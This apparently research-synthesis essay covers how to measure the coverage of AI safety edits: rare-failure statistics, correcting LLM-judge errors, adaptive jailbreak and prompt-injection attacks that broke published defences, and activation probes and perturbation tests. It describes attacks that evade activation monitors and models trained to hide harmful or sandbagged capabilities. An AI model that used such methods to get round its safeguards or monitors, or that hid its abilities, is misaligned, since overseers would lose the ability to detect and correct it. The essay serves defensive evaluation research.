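People who fail to get a phishing message can try again, and their overall chance of getting one grows with each attempt, as it does with rewordings. If each attempt succeeds independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An edit could therefore pass 300 independent tests and still not stop most people who make 100 attempts. To show that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,840 tests with no failure.

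These figures apply to 100 different requests drawn at random. For repeats of one request, 63% is a maximum. If the 1% failure rate comes from one request in 100 that always fails while the others never do, someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

Tests on real models suggest that many individual requests have a small failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per request at the least random setting, then sampled 10,000 per request at an ordinary setting. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five.

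Judge errors may have inflated these results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. The increase is probably real for many requests, but the exact shares are uncertain.

Ordinary rewording also changed the failure rates greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst of 25 plain rewordings. Running the original wording a thousand times without a failure would not have revealed that higher rate.

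Test reports should state whether they count failures by prompt or by answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes an evaluation with five answers to each of 328 prompts, in which four prompts counted as failures. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive answers, but readers can't calculate the share of answers that failed because the evaluation didn't report how many of the 1,640 did.

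### When the judge makes mistakes

The medical reviewers' question about thoroughness applies to the judge. The formula from the first section gives the expected attack success rate (ASR) for a judge with a known true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Solving it for the true rate a gives

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If it flags 28 of 1,000 answers, the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.028 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 2.0%.

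The correction depends on accurate values for the judge's two error rates. If the judge actually flags 2% of harmless answers, the true rate in this example is 0.9%, less than half the first estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that mistakes in the error rates affect the corrected estimate in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR), so the correction is least reliable with a weak judge. It also warns against using one set of error rates to compare two models. This matters for safety edits because an edited model may write garbled or half-finished answers that the judge misclassifies at different rates from the unedited model's.

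When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives (0 − 0.01) / 0.89, or −1.1%, which is impossible. A judge with an FPR of 1% has only about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 harmless answers, so its FPR on these answers is probably lower than the tester thought.

When a test finds no failure, the judge's missed harms matter more than its false alarms. The 300 clean verdicts put an upper bound of about 1% on the share of answers that the judge would flag. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, the upper bound on the share of harmful answers is 1% / 0.9, or about 1.1%, and it rises to 2% if the judge catches only half. The tester should measure the judge's catch rate on harmful answers that resemble the edited model's, for instance answers from a model with a weaker version of the edit.

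Asking the same judge several times does not remove the need to know its error rates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten verdicts from one judge on the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts, because the judges mostly repeated their mistakes.

### Failures too rare to sample

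To put the limit below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean tests. Importance sampling can reduce this by testing risky inputs more often than they occur, then giving each result less weight. If p(x) is an input's probability in the stated distribution and q(x) its probability in the test, the failure rate is

average over the test of [p(x) / q(x)] × (1 if the edit fails, 0 if not)

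Suppose an odd phrasing appears in 0.01% of phishing requests, and the tester uses it in half of a 1,000-request test. Each request with that phrasing gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the edit fails on 250 of those 500 requests and on no others, the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 20,000 requests. A random sample of 1,000 would probably have missed the phrasing. But the tester must already suspect the phrasing or have a search method that finds it.

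In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that doesn't need to find a failure. They estimated how often models with one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token on random inputs. The true rates, which they found by running billions of inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

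The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates rare events from the activations of ordinary inputs. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so that n real activations yield n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial activations that would produce the rare token. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target; a phishing message, for example, is hundreds of tokens long.

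Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both importance sampling and extrapolation. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero, which is no more informative than a test that finds no failure. Extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

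Their own method, splitting, divides a rare event into less rare steps. If one activation in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and this continues for six steps, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Splitting was less biased than extrapolation, but extrapolation could perform better when underestimates were penalized heavily, which makes sense for a safety claim.

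Splitting also works without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 runs. Length suits the method because any two answers can be compared by length, whereas two refusals to write a phishing message may give no sign of which came closer to failing. The prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so the researchers don't present their probabilities as estimates of how often such answers occur in real use.

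For harmful answers to a given request, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They steered each model against its refusal direction to make harmful answers common, sampled from the steered model and weighted each answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

This matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the weights, and the judge's errors remain.

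#### Forecasting from requests that haven't failed

Knowing each request's failure probability makes it possible to learn from requests that passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and study how its highest value grows with the number of requests. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

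and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line predicts the riskiest request in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found no failure.

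Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

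Angell and colleagues supplied that second probability and reported accurate forecasts for "unseen" requests. However, they seem to have split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests at random, which would put versions of the same request on both sides of the split and make the test easier.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

A tester who finds a few failures can fix them, but needs to know how many other kinds remain. The Good–Turing estimate answers this from the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

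chance that the next request produces an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / number of tests

Suppose 1,000 randomly drawn requests produce 12 failures of five kinds, and three of those kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next request produces a failure of an unseen kind is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, and the estimated chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is 3 / 12, or 25%. Both estimates use the three kinds that appear once because each of those failures would have been of an unseen kind if it had come last.

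The estimate requires random sampling, because a tester's choices change how many kinds appear only once. If the engineers try ten rewordings of every request that fails, each kind soon appears several times, and the estimate falls to zero even though they haven't tested any new part of the harm family. The estimate also depends on how they define a "kind". If every failure counts as its own kind, the next failure is certain to be new.

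The margin of error can also be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that works out, at 95% confidence, to about 30 percentage points either way for 300 samples and 5 points for 10,000. When a test finds no failures, the estimate is zero. Every kind of failure is still unseen, so the chance of encountering an unseen kind equals the total failure rate, which again has an upper limit of 3/n.

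Testers rarely fix n in advance, and often keep going until the result looks good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that remains valid whenever the tester stops. The method works like a series of bets that this chance is below some value u. Each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and each new kind multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). As long as the true chance is u or more, the bettor can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. Reaching that amount is good evidence that the chance is below u.

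With u = 1% and the largest bet, λ = 1, each clean test multiplies the money by 1.01, so the money reaches 20 after 302 clean tests in a row, about as many as the rule of three requires. But a single new kind of failure would lose 99% of the money, so the method spreads its bets over many sizes and starting times. In an experiment on real sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, the tester needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of an unseen kind was below 10%.

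### Someone who picks the input

All these limits apply to inputs that arrive with known probabilities. If those probabilities change, but no input becomes more than B times as common as in the tested distribution, the failure rate is at most B times the old limit. Li and colleagues can therefore adjust their method for a test distribution that differs from real use, provided the ratio between the two distributions is known and bounded.

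Suppose the test puts an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and B is the largest factor by which any request can become more common after the test. If B is 100, the failure rate in use could be as high as 100%. B can be much larger than that, because someone who finds one phrasing that always works can send only that phrasing. If it made up one in a million of the requests the test sampled from, B is a million.

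Sampling can't rule out such an input either. A model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If exactly one of them made the edit fail, a tester sampling prompts uniformly would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ tests without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1 in 10⁹⁴.

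## What happens when the attack is designed against the edit?

Attackers read the model's answer to each attempt and use it to change the next one, so they may find a failing prompt that random sampling would almost never find, even if it is the only one among 10⁹⁴. Two research teams attacked representation rerouting (RR) with stronger methods than those in its original evaluation, and both reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. That figure needs careful interpretation because one team used inputs that nobody could type and both allowed many tries per request.

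### Why a fixed set of attacks can mislead

The attacks in a static suite usually come from earlier work, where they succeeded against other models. If an edited model has a low attack success rate, the edit may be strong, or the attacks may not suit that model. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested agents on 80 prompt-injection tasks, in which the material an agent reads contains hidden instructions. The benchmark's own fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, but a search that adjusted its attempts to the model's responses succeeded 75% of the time. In a test that used only the fixed attack, an edit to GPT-5 Mini that did nothing would still have had a 0% attack success rate.

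The score also depends on whether the suite contains attacks that the developers used for tuning. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined AlphaSteer, an earlier run-time edit that learns from examples of jailbreaks. They trained it for Mistral 7B on one, two, three or all of six well-known attack families, and scored the harmfulness of the model's answers as a percentage. The table averages their scores separately for the families used in training and those left out.

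| Attack families in training | Harm score on those families | Harm score on the other families |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8% | 32.3% |
| Two | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Three | 4.7% | 29.6% |
| All six | 5.9% | – |

For an edit trained on three families, a tester would report 4.7% by running those three and 29.6% by running the other three. Training on more families did little to lower the score on the ones left out. On one of them, the score fell only from 38.5% to 35.7% as the training data grew from one family to three, then dropped to 7.8% once the data included that family.

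The researchers trained their own edit on simulated activations instead of real jailbreaks. They report attack success rates mostly below 5% on the six families, across three models. This is a much better result on unseen attacks, but the test still uses a fixed list of well-known families.

### What an adaptive test needs

Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, since designs leak and developers often publish them. A tester should therefore give the attacker a description of the edit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the language model that wrote the attacks received the method section of each defence's paper.

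Knowing a defence's design doesn't guarantee a strong attack, as JBShield shows. JBShield checks a prompt's activations for two concepts, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks, and a second component edits the activations to counter the attack. Its developers tested it against an attack modified to get around it and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) also found that simple modifications did not beat it consistently, but they used what they learned from each failed version to design the next. Their final attack averaged an ASR of 46.2% against the detector and reached up to 30.7% against the full defence with its edit. The developers had reported 0% because their adaptive test ended too early. Recalibrating JBShield on different numbers of examples did not stop the final attack.

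Testing with only one attack method can also be misleading. *SpanGuard* (2026) compares two defences against prompt injection, SpanGuard and AttriGuard, under two kinds of adaptive search. The first search succeeded 12.9% of the time against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard, so AttriGuard looked slightly safer. The second reversed the order, succeeding 0% of the time against SpanGuard and 19.4% against AttriGuard. A worst-case claim depends on the highest figure for each defence, so SpanGuard did better, with 12.9% compared with 19.4%. However, all these percentages would fit a sample of just 31 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

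The tester should also state the attack's budget, including the number of attempts per request, the computing time and the number of fresh starts. A search may stop making progress before it has found all the edit's weaknesses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search could query the target 800 times but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. It succeeded in 69% of 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. This comparison favours the humans because many people tried each combination, while the search had only one run. Among participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

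Each promising input also needs several sampled answers, because an input that works only some of the time can fail on a single try. But more answers give the judge more chances to make mistakes, and a search may find inputs that exploit them. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that an automated attacker raised its score without achieving the attack's real goal, and that the researchers checked every attack by hand before counting it.

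### When an unlimited attack scores 10%

In July 2024, a month after Zou and colleagues introduced RR, Schwinn and Geisler (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024) repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker replaces text with optimised input vectors. Someone typing text can only use the vectors that belong to real tokens, but someone with the model's weights can feed in any vectors.

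Schwinn and Geisler thought the success rates that Zou and colleagues had reported for this attack were suspiciously low. In other areas of machine learning, an attack that can change the input without limit should succeed every time. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel in a photo of a cat can turn it into a photo of a dog. When such an attack mostly fails, the most likely explanation is that the method used to search for a successful input was poor.

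They improved the search without tuning it, then judged 20 answers per request as it ran.

| Version of the test | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search, at no extra computing cost | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better search, with 20 answers judged per request | 100% | 100% |

False alarms among the 20 answers could have inflated the last row, so Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers that the judge had counted as harmful. They found one mistake, on a request that had other harmful answers anyway. Among 20 answers that the judge had passed as harmless, they found three harmful ones. The check is small, but if about 19 in 20 flagged answers are harmful, false alarms can't explain a rise from 10% to 100%.

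Testers can use the same reasoning to check any attack. Before trusting a low score from an attack that can use only text, they can remove the limits and see whether the score rises to nearly 100%. If it doesn't, the search is probably too weak for the first score to mean much. The check can raise a false alarm, because an edit that removed every route to the harm would also produce a low score. Schwinn and Geisler accept that the rule from other fields may not carry over fully to language models. For RR, the better search showed that the low score came from a weak search.

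The same attack reached 100% on three models without RR, including Llama 2 7B Chat, so a score of 100% in this test doesn't show that RR is worse than other defences. The attack also needs more access than a customer has through a chat window. Schwinn and Geisler call this level of access unrealistically strong for models that companies keep on their own servers, and consider it relevant mainly to models with published weights. Zou and colleagues had called this attack unrealistically strong in their original paper, although they also presented attacks of this kind as stand-ins for worst-case assumptions about an attacker. They released their code and models and helped with the retest.

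*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which proposes a successor to RR, accepts the finding and describes circuit breakers as less effective against attacks on the input vectors. Another independent check in July 2024 found that prompts made of ordinary tokens could also break the Llama-3 version if the attacker used the model's internals to find them.

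### An attacker that learns from its failures

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is a greater concern for a company that offers phishing protection through a chat service. It tested 12 published defences, including RR. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On HarmBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues had used, the attack on RR reached a 100% success rate with text prompts.

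The attacker was a language model without safety training. It made up to five attempts per session, each time sending a prompt and receiving the answer and a score. It had 32 sessions per request, for a maximum of 160 attempts, and training between sessions improved its attacks. Some of Zou and colleagues' original attacks had also searched for prompts that worked, but none was designed against RR.

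The attacker's score depended partly on the probabilities that the defended model gave to particular words, which most chat windows don't show. The result therefore applies directly to anyone who runs a copy of the model or uses a service that reveals these probabilities. Someone who sees only the answers would have a harder task, though expert testers with just a chat window still broke RR on about half their requests.

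Part of the gap between the original scores and 100% could also come from the number of attempts, because more attempts will succeed on more requests even if the attacker learns nothing from them. To separate this effect from the effect of adapting, a tester would give the static attacks 160 attempts per request as well. The tester would also run the adaptive attack on the unedited model to see how much difference the edit makes.

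The paper's explanation for the failure fits RR poorly, because RR trains on harmful answers and its training text contained no attacks. The paper groups RR with defences that train on existing attacks, and argues that such training doesn't generalise to new ones. The 100% result counts just as much against RR, but it needs a different explanation.

### What does it cost to break an edit?

With enough effort, attackers broke most of these defences, so ASR at a very large budget hardly distinguishes a useless edit from one that makes an attacker work for a week. Measuring the effort a successful attack takes might distinguish them. The table gives some results from *The Attacker Moves Second* on prompt injection, and its last column counts queries up to the first success. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions, PIGuard is a separate detector, and MELON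 runs the agent twice to look for signs of an attack.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

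Training Llama 3.3 against injections cut the success of the fixed attack by a factor of seven, but it raised the median number of queries in a successful search by a factor of less than three, from 14 to 37. An automated program can easily send the extra 23. These medians leave out every case that the search failed to break within 800 queries, so they understate how many queries it takes to break the better defences. A fuller report would give the share of requests broken within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

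The researchers chose not to measure how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day isn't secure in the way cryptography is, where an attack would need more computation than anyone has. That is the right standard for a claim of worst-case coverage. But for a company that only wants to reduce phishing, it does matter how hard a defence is to break.

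An attack designed against the edit matters more if the attacker can reuse a working prompt. Suppose each search costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, so a working prompt costs $40 on average. If every phishing message needs its own search, that price would put off many scammers. If one prompt works for 1,000 messages, each message costs four cents. Testers should try each successful prompt on other requests and report how often it works. The cost of searching also offers little protection when an attacker can get the same message from an unprotected model for free.

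Derya and Sunar built a detector to replace JBShield, and they report both the attack success rate and the computation an attack requires. Their strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the detector's design, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. They were testing their own work, and what happened with JBShield is a reason to wait until someone else has tried to break the new detector.

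RR does stop most low-effort attacks, including almost all plain requests and most attacks copied from elsewhere. It also resists some methods that apply one fixed change to every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes a model that hides an ability unless it receives a password. In the ordinary version of this model, one fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After RR, the fixed change recovered none of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The paper limits its claim to these methods and notes that attacks tailored to each input do break RR.

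### An edit that held up better

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested a run-time edit against prompt injection with several kinds of attacker. The edit subtracts a direction associated with following instructions from every token that a tool returns, then restores the activation's original length:

h' = |h| × (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it and α sets the strength. If h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, subtracting ασd gives (0, 4), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). The edit applies to all material from tools, whether or not it contains an attack, so it doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

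| Test of the edited model | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay of 2,052 attacks that people wrote for an earlier contest | None succeeded |
| Optimised attack by someone with the weights and the exact edit | At most 2 of 52 succeeded |
| Adaptive search that saw only the model's outputs | 3 of 18 succeeded |
| Adaptive attacker on a benchmark of agent tasks | 17.5% and 18.8% on two models (67% and 73% without the edit) |

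The edit cut the last attacker's success by about three quarters, which is much better than most of the 12 defences did in 2025. This result doesn't establish worst-case coverage, because several attacks worked. Russinovich also designed the edit he was testing, so an independent team might find more attacks that work.

The attacker with the most access had the lowest success rate of the three adaptive attackers, about 4%, compared with 17% for the search that saw only outputs. With so few cases, the 95% intervals overlap (roughly 1% to 13% and 6% to 39%). A low success rate can be falsely reassuring, even when the attacker knows everything, if the search method is weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that methods using the model's internals are still unreliable for finding text prompts, and generally recommends methods that work directly with text.

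The edit was less effective against a subtler attack, in which the agent makes the call its user asked for but with a value the attacker chose. The agent might send the requested email, but to the wrong address. The edit resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. Russinovich could read the model's decision to accept the attacker's value from its activations only as the model wrote that value. The edit acts earlier, as the model reads the tool's output. Applying it while the model was writing didn't remove the decision either.

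### Which premise fails?

The argument for RR assumed that one shared process produces the harm, that the training examples set off this process, that moving the activations stops the harm, and that the model has no other route to the harm. The successful attacks on RR show that at least one of these premises is false, but we can't tell which because the testers recorded the model's answers and not its activations.

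The engineers could find out why an attack succeeded by comparing the edited model's activations during the attack with those of the frozen original on the same text. If the two are almost the same, the edit never took effect, and the training examples probably missed this form of the process. If the activations have moved as far as they do on harmful text that the edit stops, but the model still writes the phishing message, then either the process still works after the move or the model is using a different one.

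Evidence from other defences points towards the first of these, a gap in what the edit recognises. Derya and Sunar found that their attack prompts produced a pattern of activations across the layers unlike that of either ordinary harmful prompts or harmless ones. An edit tuned on ordinary harmful prompts could easily miss such a pattern. But they measured activations on the prompt, while RR trains on the answer, and an unusual prompt could still lead to the usual activations once the model starts to write.

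CounterSteer's results are more direct evidence against a single shared process, at least for prompt injection. An edit to the tool's output usually stopped the agent from following an injected instruction to use a different tool. When the instruction only changed a value, the decision appeared later and the same edit often missed it, even though a user would call both attacks the same harm.

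## Can evidence from inside the model show that the harm is out of reach?

Comparing activations can help engineers find out why an attack succeeded. They might also hope to use activations to argue that future attacks will fail. Tests with prompts cover only the prompts that someone tried, but evidence that the edit had disabled whatever the model uses to write phishing messages would apply to untried prompts too.

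Engineers can look for such evidence in two ways. They can read the activations, using a probe to find out what they contain without changing the model's computation. Or they can perturb the model's activations or weights to see how large a change it takes before the model writes a phishing message.

### Reading activations

Kramár and colleagues note that probes began as a diagnostic tool for testing what information a simple classifier could extract from a model's activations. When a probe finds nothing, the information may be absent or the probe may have missed it. A claim that the edit covers phishing depends on a probe finding nothing, which is less certain evidence than a probe finding something.

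Probes can miss many harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested detectors on harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The three models answered 366, 411 and 568 persuasively worded requests that an activation monitor and a separate text classifier had both let through. Of the 38 detectors the paper compared on reworded requests, the only ones that did better than watching for a refusal were tied to the model's own decision to refuse. Such a detector will probably miss many of the requests that the model fails to refuse, so if it flags nothing, that adds little to what the model's answers already show.

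Probe readings can also change for trivial reasons. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos disturb the activations that probes read, even though the model still largely interprets the request correctly.

An edit makes it even harder to detect harm from a model's activations, because it is designed to change them. A probe trained on the unedited model may not detect harm in the changed activations. The engineers could train a new probe on the edited model, but they would need examples of its harmful answers, and a fairly good edit leaves few of those.

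Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attackers can optimise inputs so that activation monitors miss harmful behaviour. A negative result from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the harm is absent once someone optimises inputs to evade detection. It may still help to estimate coverage of ordinary requests, if the tester knows the monitor's error rates on similar requests, but it can't support a claim of worst-case coverage.

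### Models that pass a probe and fail under a small push

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to show how wrong a clean test result can be. They compared three versions each of three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B: the original (base), one fine-tuned to be openly harmful, and one they call "dissociated". They trained the dissociated version to refuse like the base in normal use but to comply when they added one small, fixed vector to its activations at a middle layer.

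Ordinary checks gave little sign of the difference. On 60 direct harmful requests, the dissociated models gave harmful answers no more often than their base models: 0% for both versions of Gemma, 0% for dissociated Llama and 2% for its base, and 5% for dissociated Qwen and 13% for its base. A probe trained on each base model to distinguish refusals from compliant answers was almost perfectly accurate on both the base and dissociated versions.

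However, that probe used activations from the text of the answers. When the researchers looked at the last token of the request instead, the dissociated models' activations at the middle layer had moved 98% to 99% of the way from the base model's towards those of the openly harmful version. Measuring there would have exposed these models. But the researchers needed the harmful version to know which direction to measure. An auditor would have to build one and guess where in the model to look.

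Tests with prompts also gave some sign of the weakness. On 15 requests with simple jailbreak wording, the dissociated Llama gave five harmful answers and its base gave none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to chance, since the difference went the other way for Gemma. They may have dismissed it too quickly, because when they ran an automated search for working prompts on 25 other requests, it succeeded on 52% with the dissociated Llama and 16% with the base. For this model at least, a larger or stronger prompt test would probably have revealed the problem.

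In the main experiment, the researchers took each of 100 harmful requests and searched for a change to the middle-layer activations that would make the model comply. They limited the size of the change to 6% of the typical length of an activation, which matched the size of the vector used in training. The search did not use that vector's direction.

They also ran a control that applied a change of the same size in a random direction, because any model will misbehave if its activations are disturbed enough. If random changes had caused as much harm as the searched ones, the result would have shown only that the models were fragile. A large gap means that a particular direction leads to the harm.

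| Share of requests with a harmful answer | Base, random change | Base, searched change | Dissociated, random change | Dissociated, searched change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 3% | 0% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 9% | 1% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12% | 48% | 7% | 82% |

The searched changes produced harmful answers on 54% to 86% of requests to the dissociated models, compared with 3% to 48% for the base models and at most 12% for random changes. The result for the ordinary Qwen may be the most useful to a tester, because nobody planted a weakness in that model. It gave harmful answers to only 13% of direct requests, but to 48% with a small searched change.

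Fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a similar result. Enough of it makes any small open model comply with harmful requests, so Jiang and colleagues measured how many training steps each version needed before it complied with 80% of 60 test requests. The dissociated models had reached 80% by step 5, the first step measured, after 20 examples. The base models took an average of 10 steps for Gemma, 17 for Llama and 25 for Qwen. With training examples from a different source, the dissociated Gemma took 13 steps and its base took 20, while the dissociated Llama and Qwen still took 5.

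The researchers call this an existence proof. It shows that a model can pass such checks and still be close to harm, but not how often that happens to models with a safety edit. Their training explicitly rewarded the hidden weakness, which no safety edit does, and all three models are small.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score

A success rate doesn't show how hard the tester had to push. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS), which compares the loss of safety with the size of the change that caused it:

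LVS = max(S(y) − S(y'), 0) / (log(1 + |δ|) + 0.0001)

Here y is the model's normal answer, y' is its answer after the change δ, and |δ| is the length of δ. S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, with higher scores meaning safer answers. If the answer becomes safer, the numerator is zero. The small constant prevents division by zero.

Suppose a change of length 19 lowers the harmlessness score from 2.0 to 0.5. The numerator is 1.5 and the denominator is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, so the LVS is about 0.5. If the same loss takes a change of length 38, the LVS is about 0.41. Doubling the required length lowers the LVS by less than a fifth because the logarithm compresses large differences in length.

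Each model's score is the median over the test prompts. At the middle layer, with one fixed limit on the size of the change, the dissociated Gemma scored 0.56 and its base 0.22. The corresponding scores were 0.71 and 0.23 for Llama, and 0.22 and 0.08 for Qwen. The dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their bases. These figures come from 24 prompts per model, and for Qwen the 95% interval for the typical difference on a single prompt includes zero.

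A low LVS does not by itself show that an edit covers every instance of a harm. An openly harmful model scores near zero because it has no safety left to lose, so a low score can only be interpreted alongside the success rate on unperturbed requests. The median score can also be zero when nearly half the prompts fail. At one of the last layers of the dissociated Qwen, the LVS was 0.000 although the judge counted 25% of the answers as harmful. The highest scores are therefore also useful for finding rare failures.

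If an edited model has a lower LVS than the original, part of the fall could come from a change in the scale of its activations. The researchers set the limit on δ relative to the size of the activations, and representation rerouting (RR) often makes activations on harmful text much larger. The same relative limit could then allow a larger δ, which increases the denominator of the LVS formula.

### What does a passed perturbation test prove?

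Jiang and colleagues also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests for each. These models have no openly harmful twin, so the fixed push followed each model's own direction from harmful to harmless requests. For four of the models, the table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Dolphin is a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training.

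| Model | No change | Searched change | Random change of the same size | Fixed push | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

The RR version stayed at zero on every intervention, even though stronger attacks, including some that used only text prompts, had already reached a 100% attack success rate against RR. This test therefore missed harmful behaviour that attacks could still produce.

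Under the searched change, the unedited Llama gave a harmful answer to only one of the 60 requests, so RR had almost nothing to improve. Under the fixed push, the unedited model gave about five harmful answers and the RR version gave none, which is better evidence for the edit but still a small difference. Dolphin, the intended positive control (a model in which the test should find harm), answers most harmful requests even without these changes, so it can't show whether the search would find a hidden weakness in a model of this size.

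The search may also have had the wrong goal for RR. It looked for changes that would make the answer open with a phrase of agreement, but a model with RR often begins a harmful answer and then produces nonsense. The choice of measure can matter a lot. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, an intervention on a released model with circuit breakers seemed to recover 89% of a hidden ability when the researchers looked only at the choice of answer, but only 35% when the model wrote freely, and much of that text was incoherent. A perturbation search that aims only at the opening may make the opposite error and miss changes that lead to a complete harmful answer.

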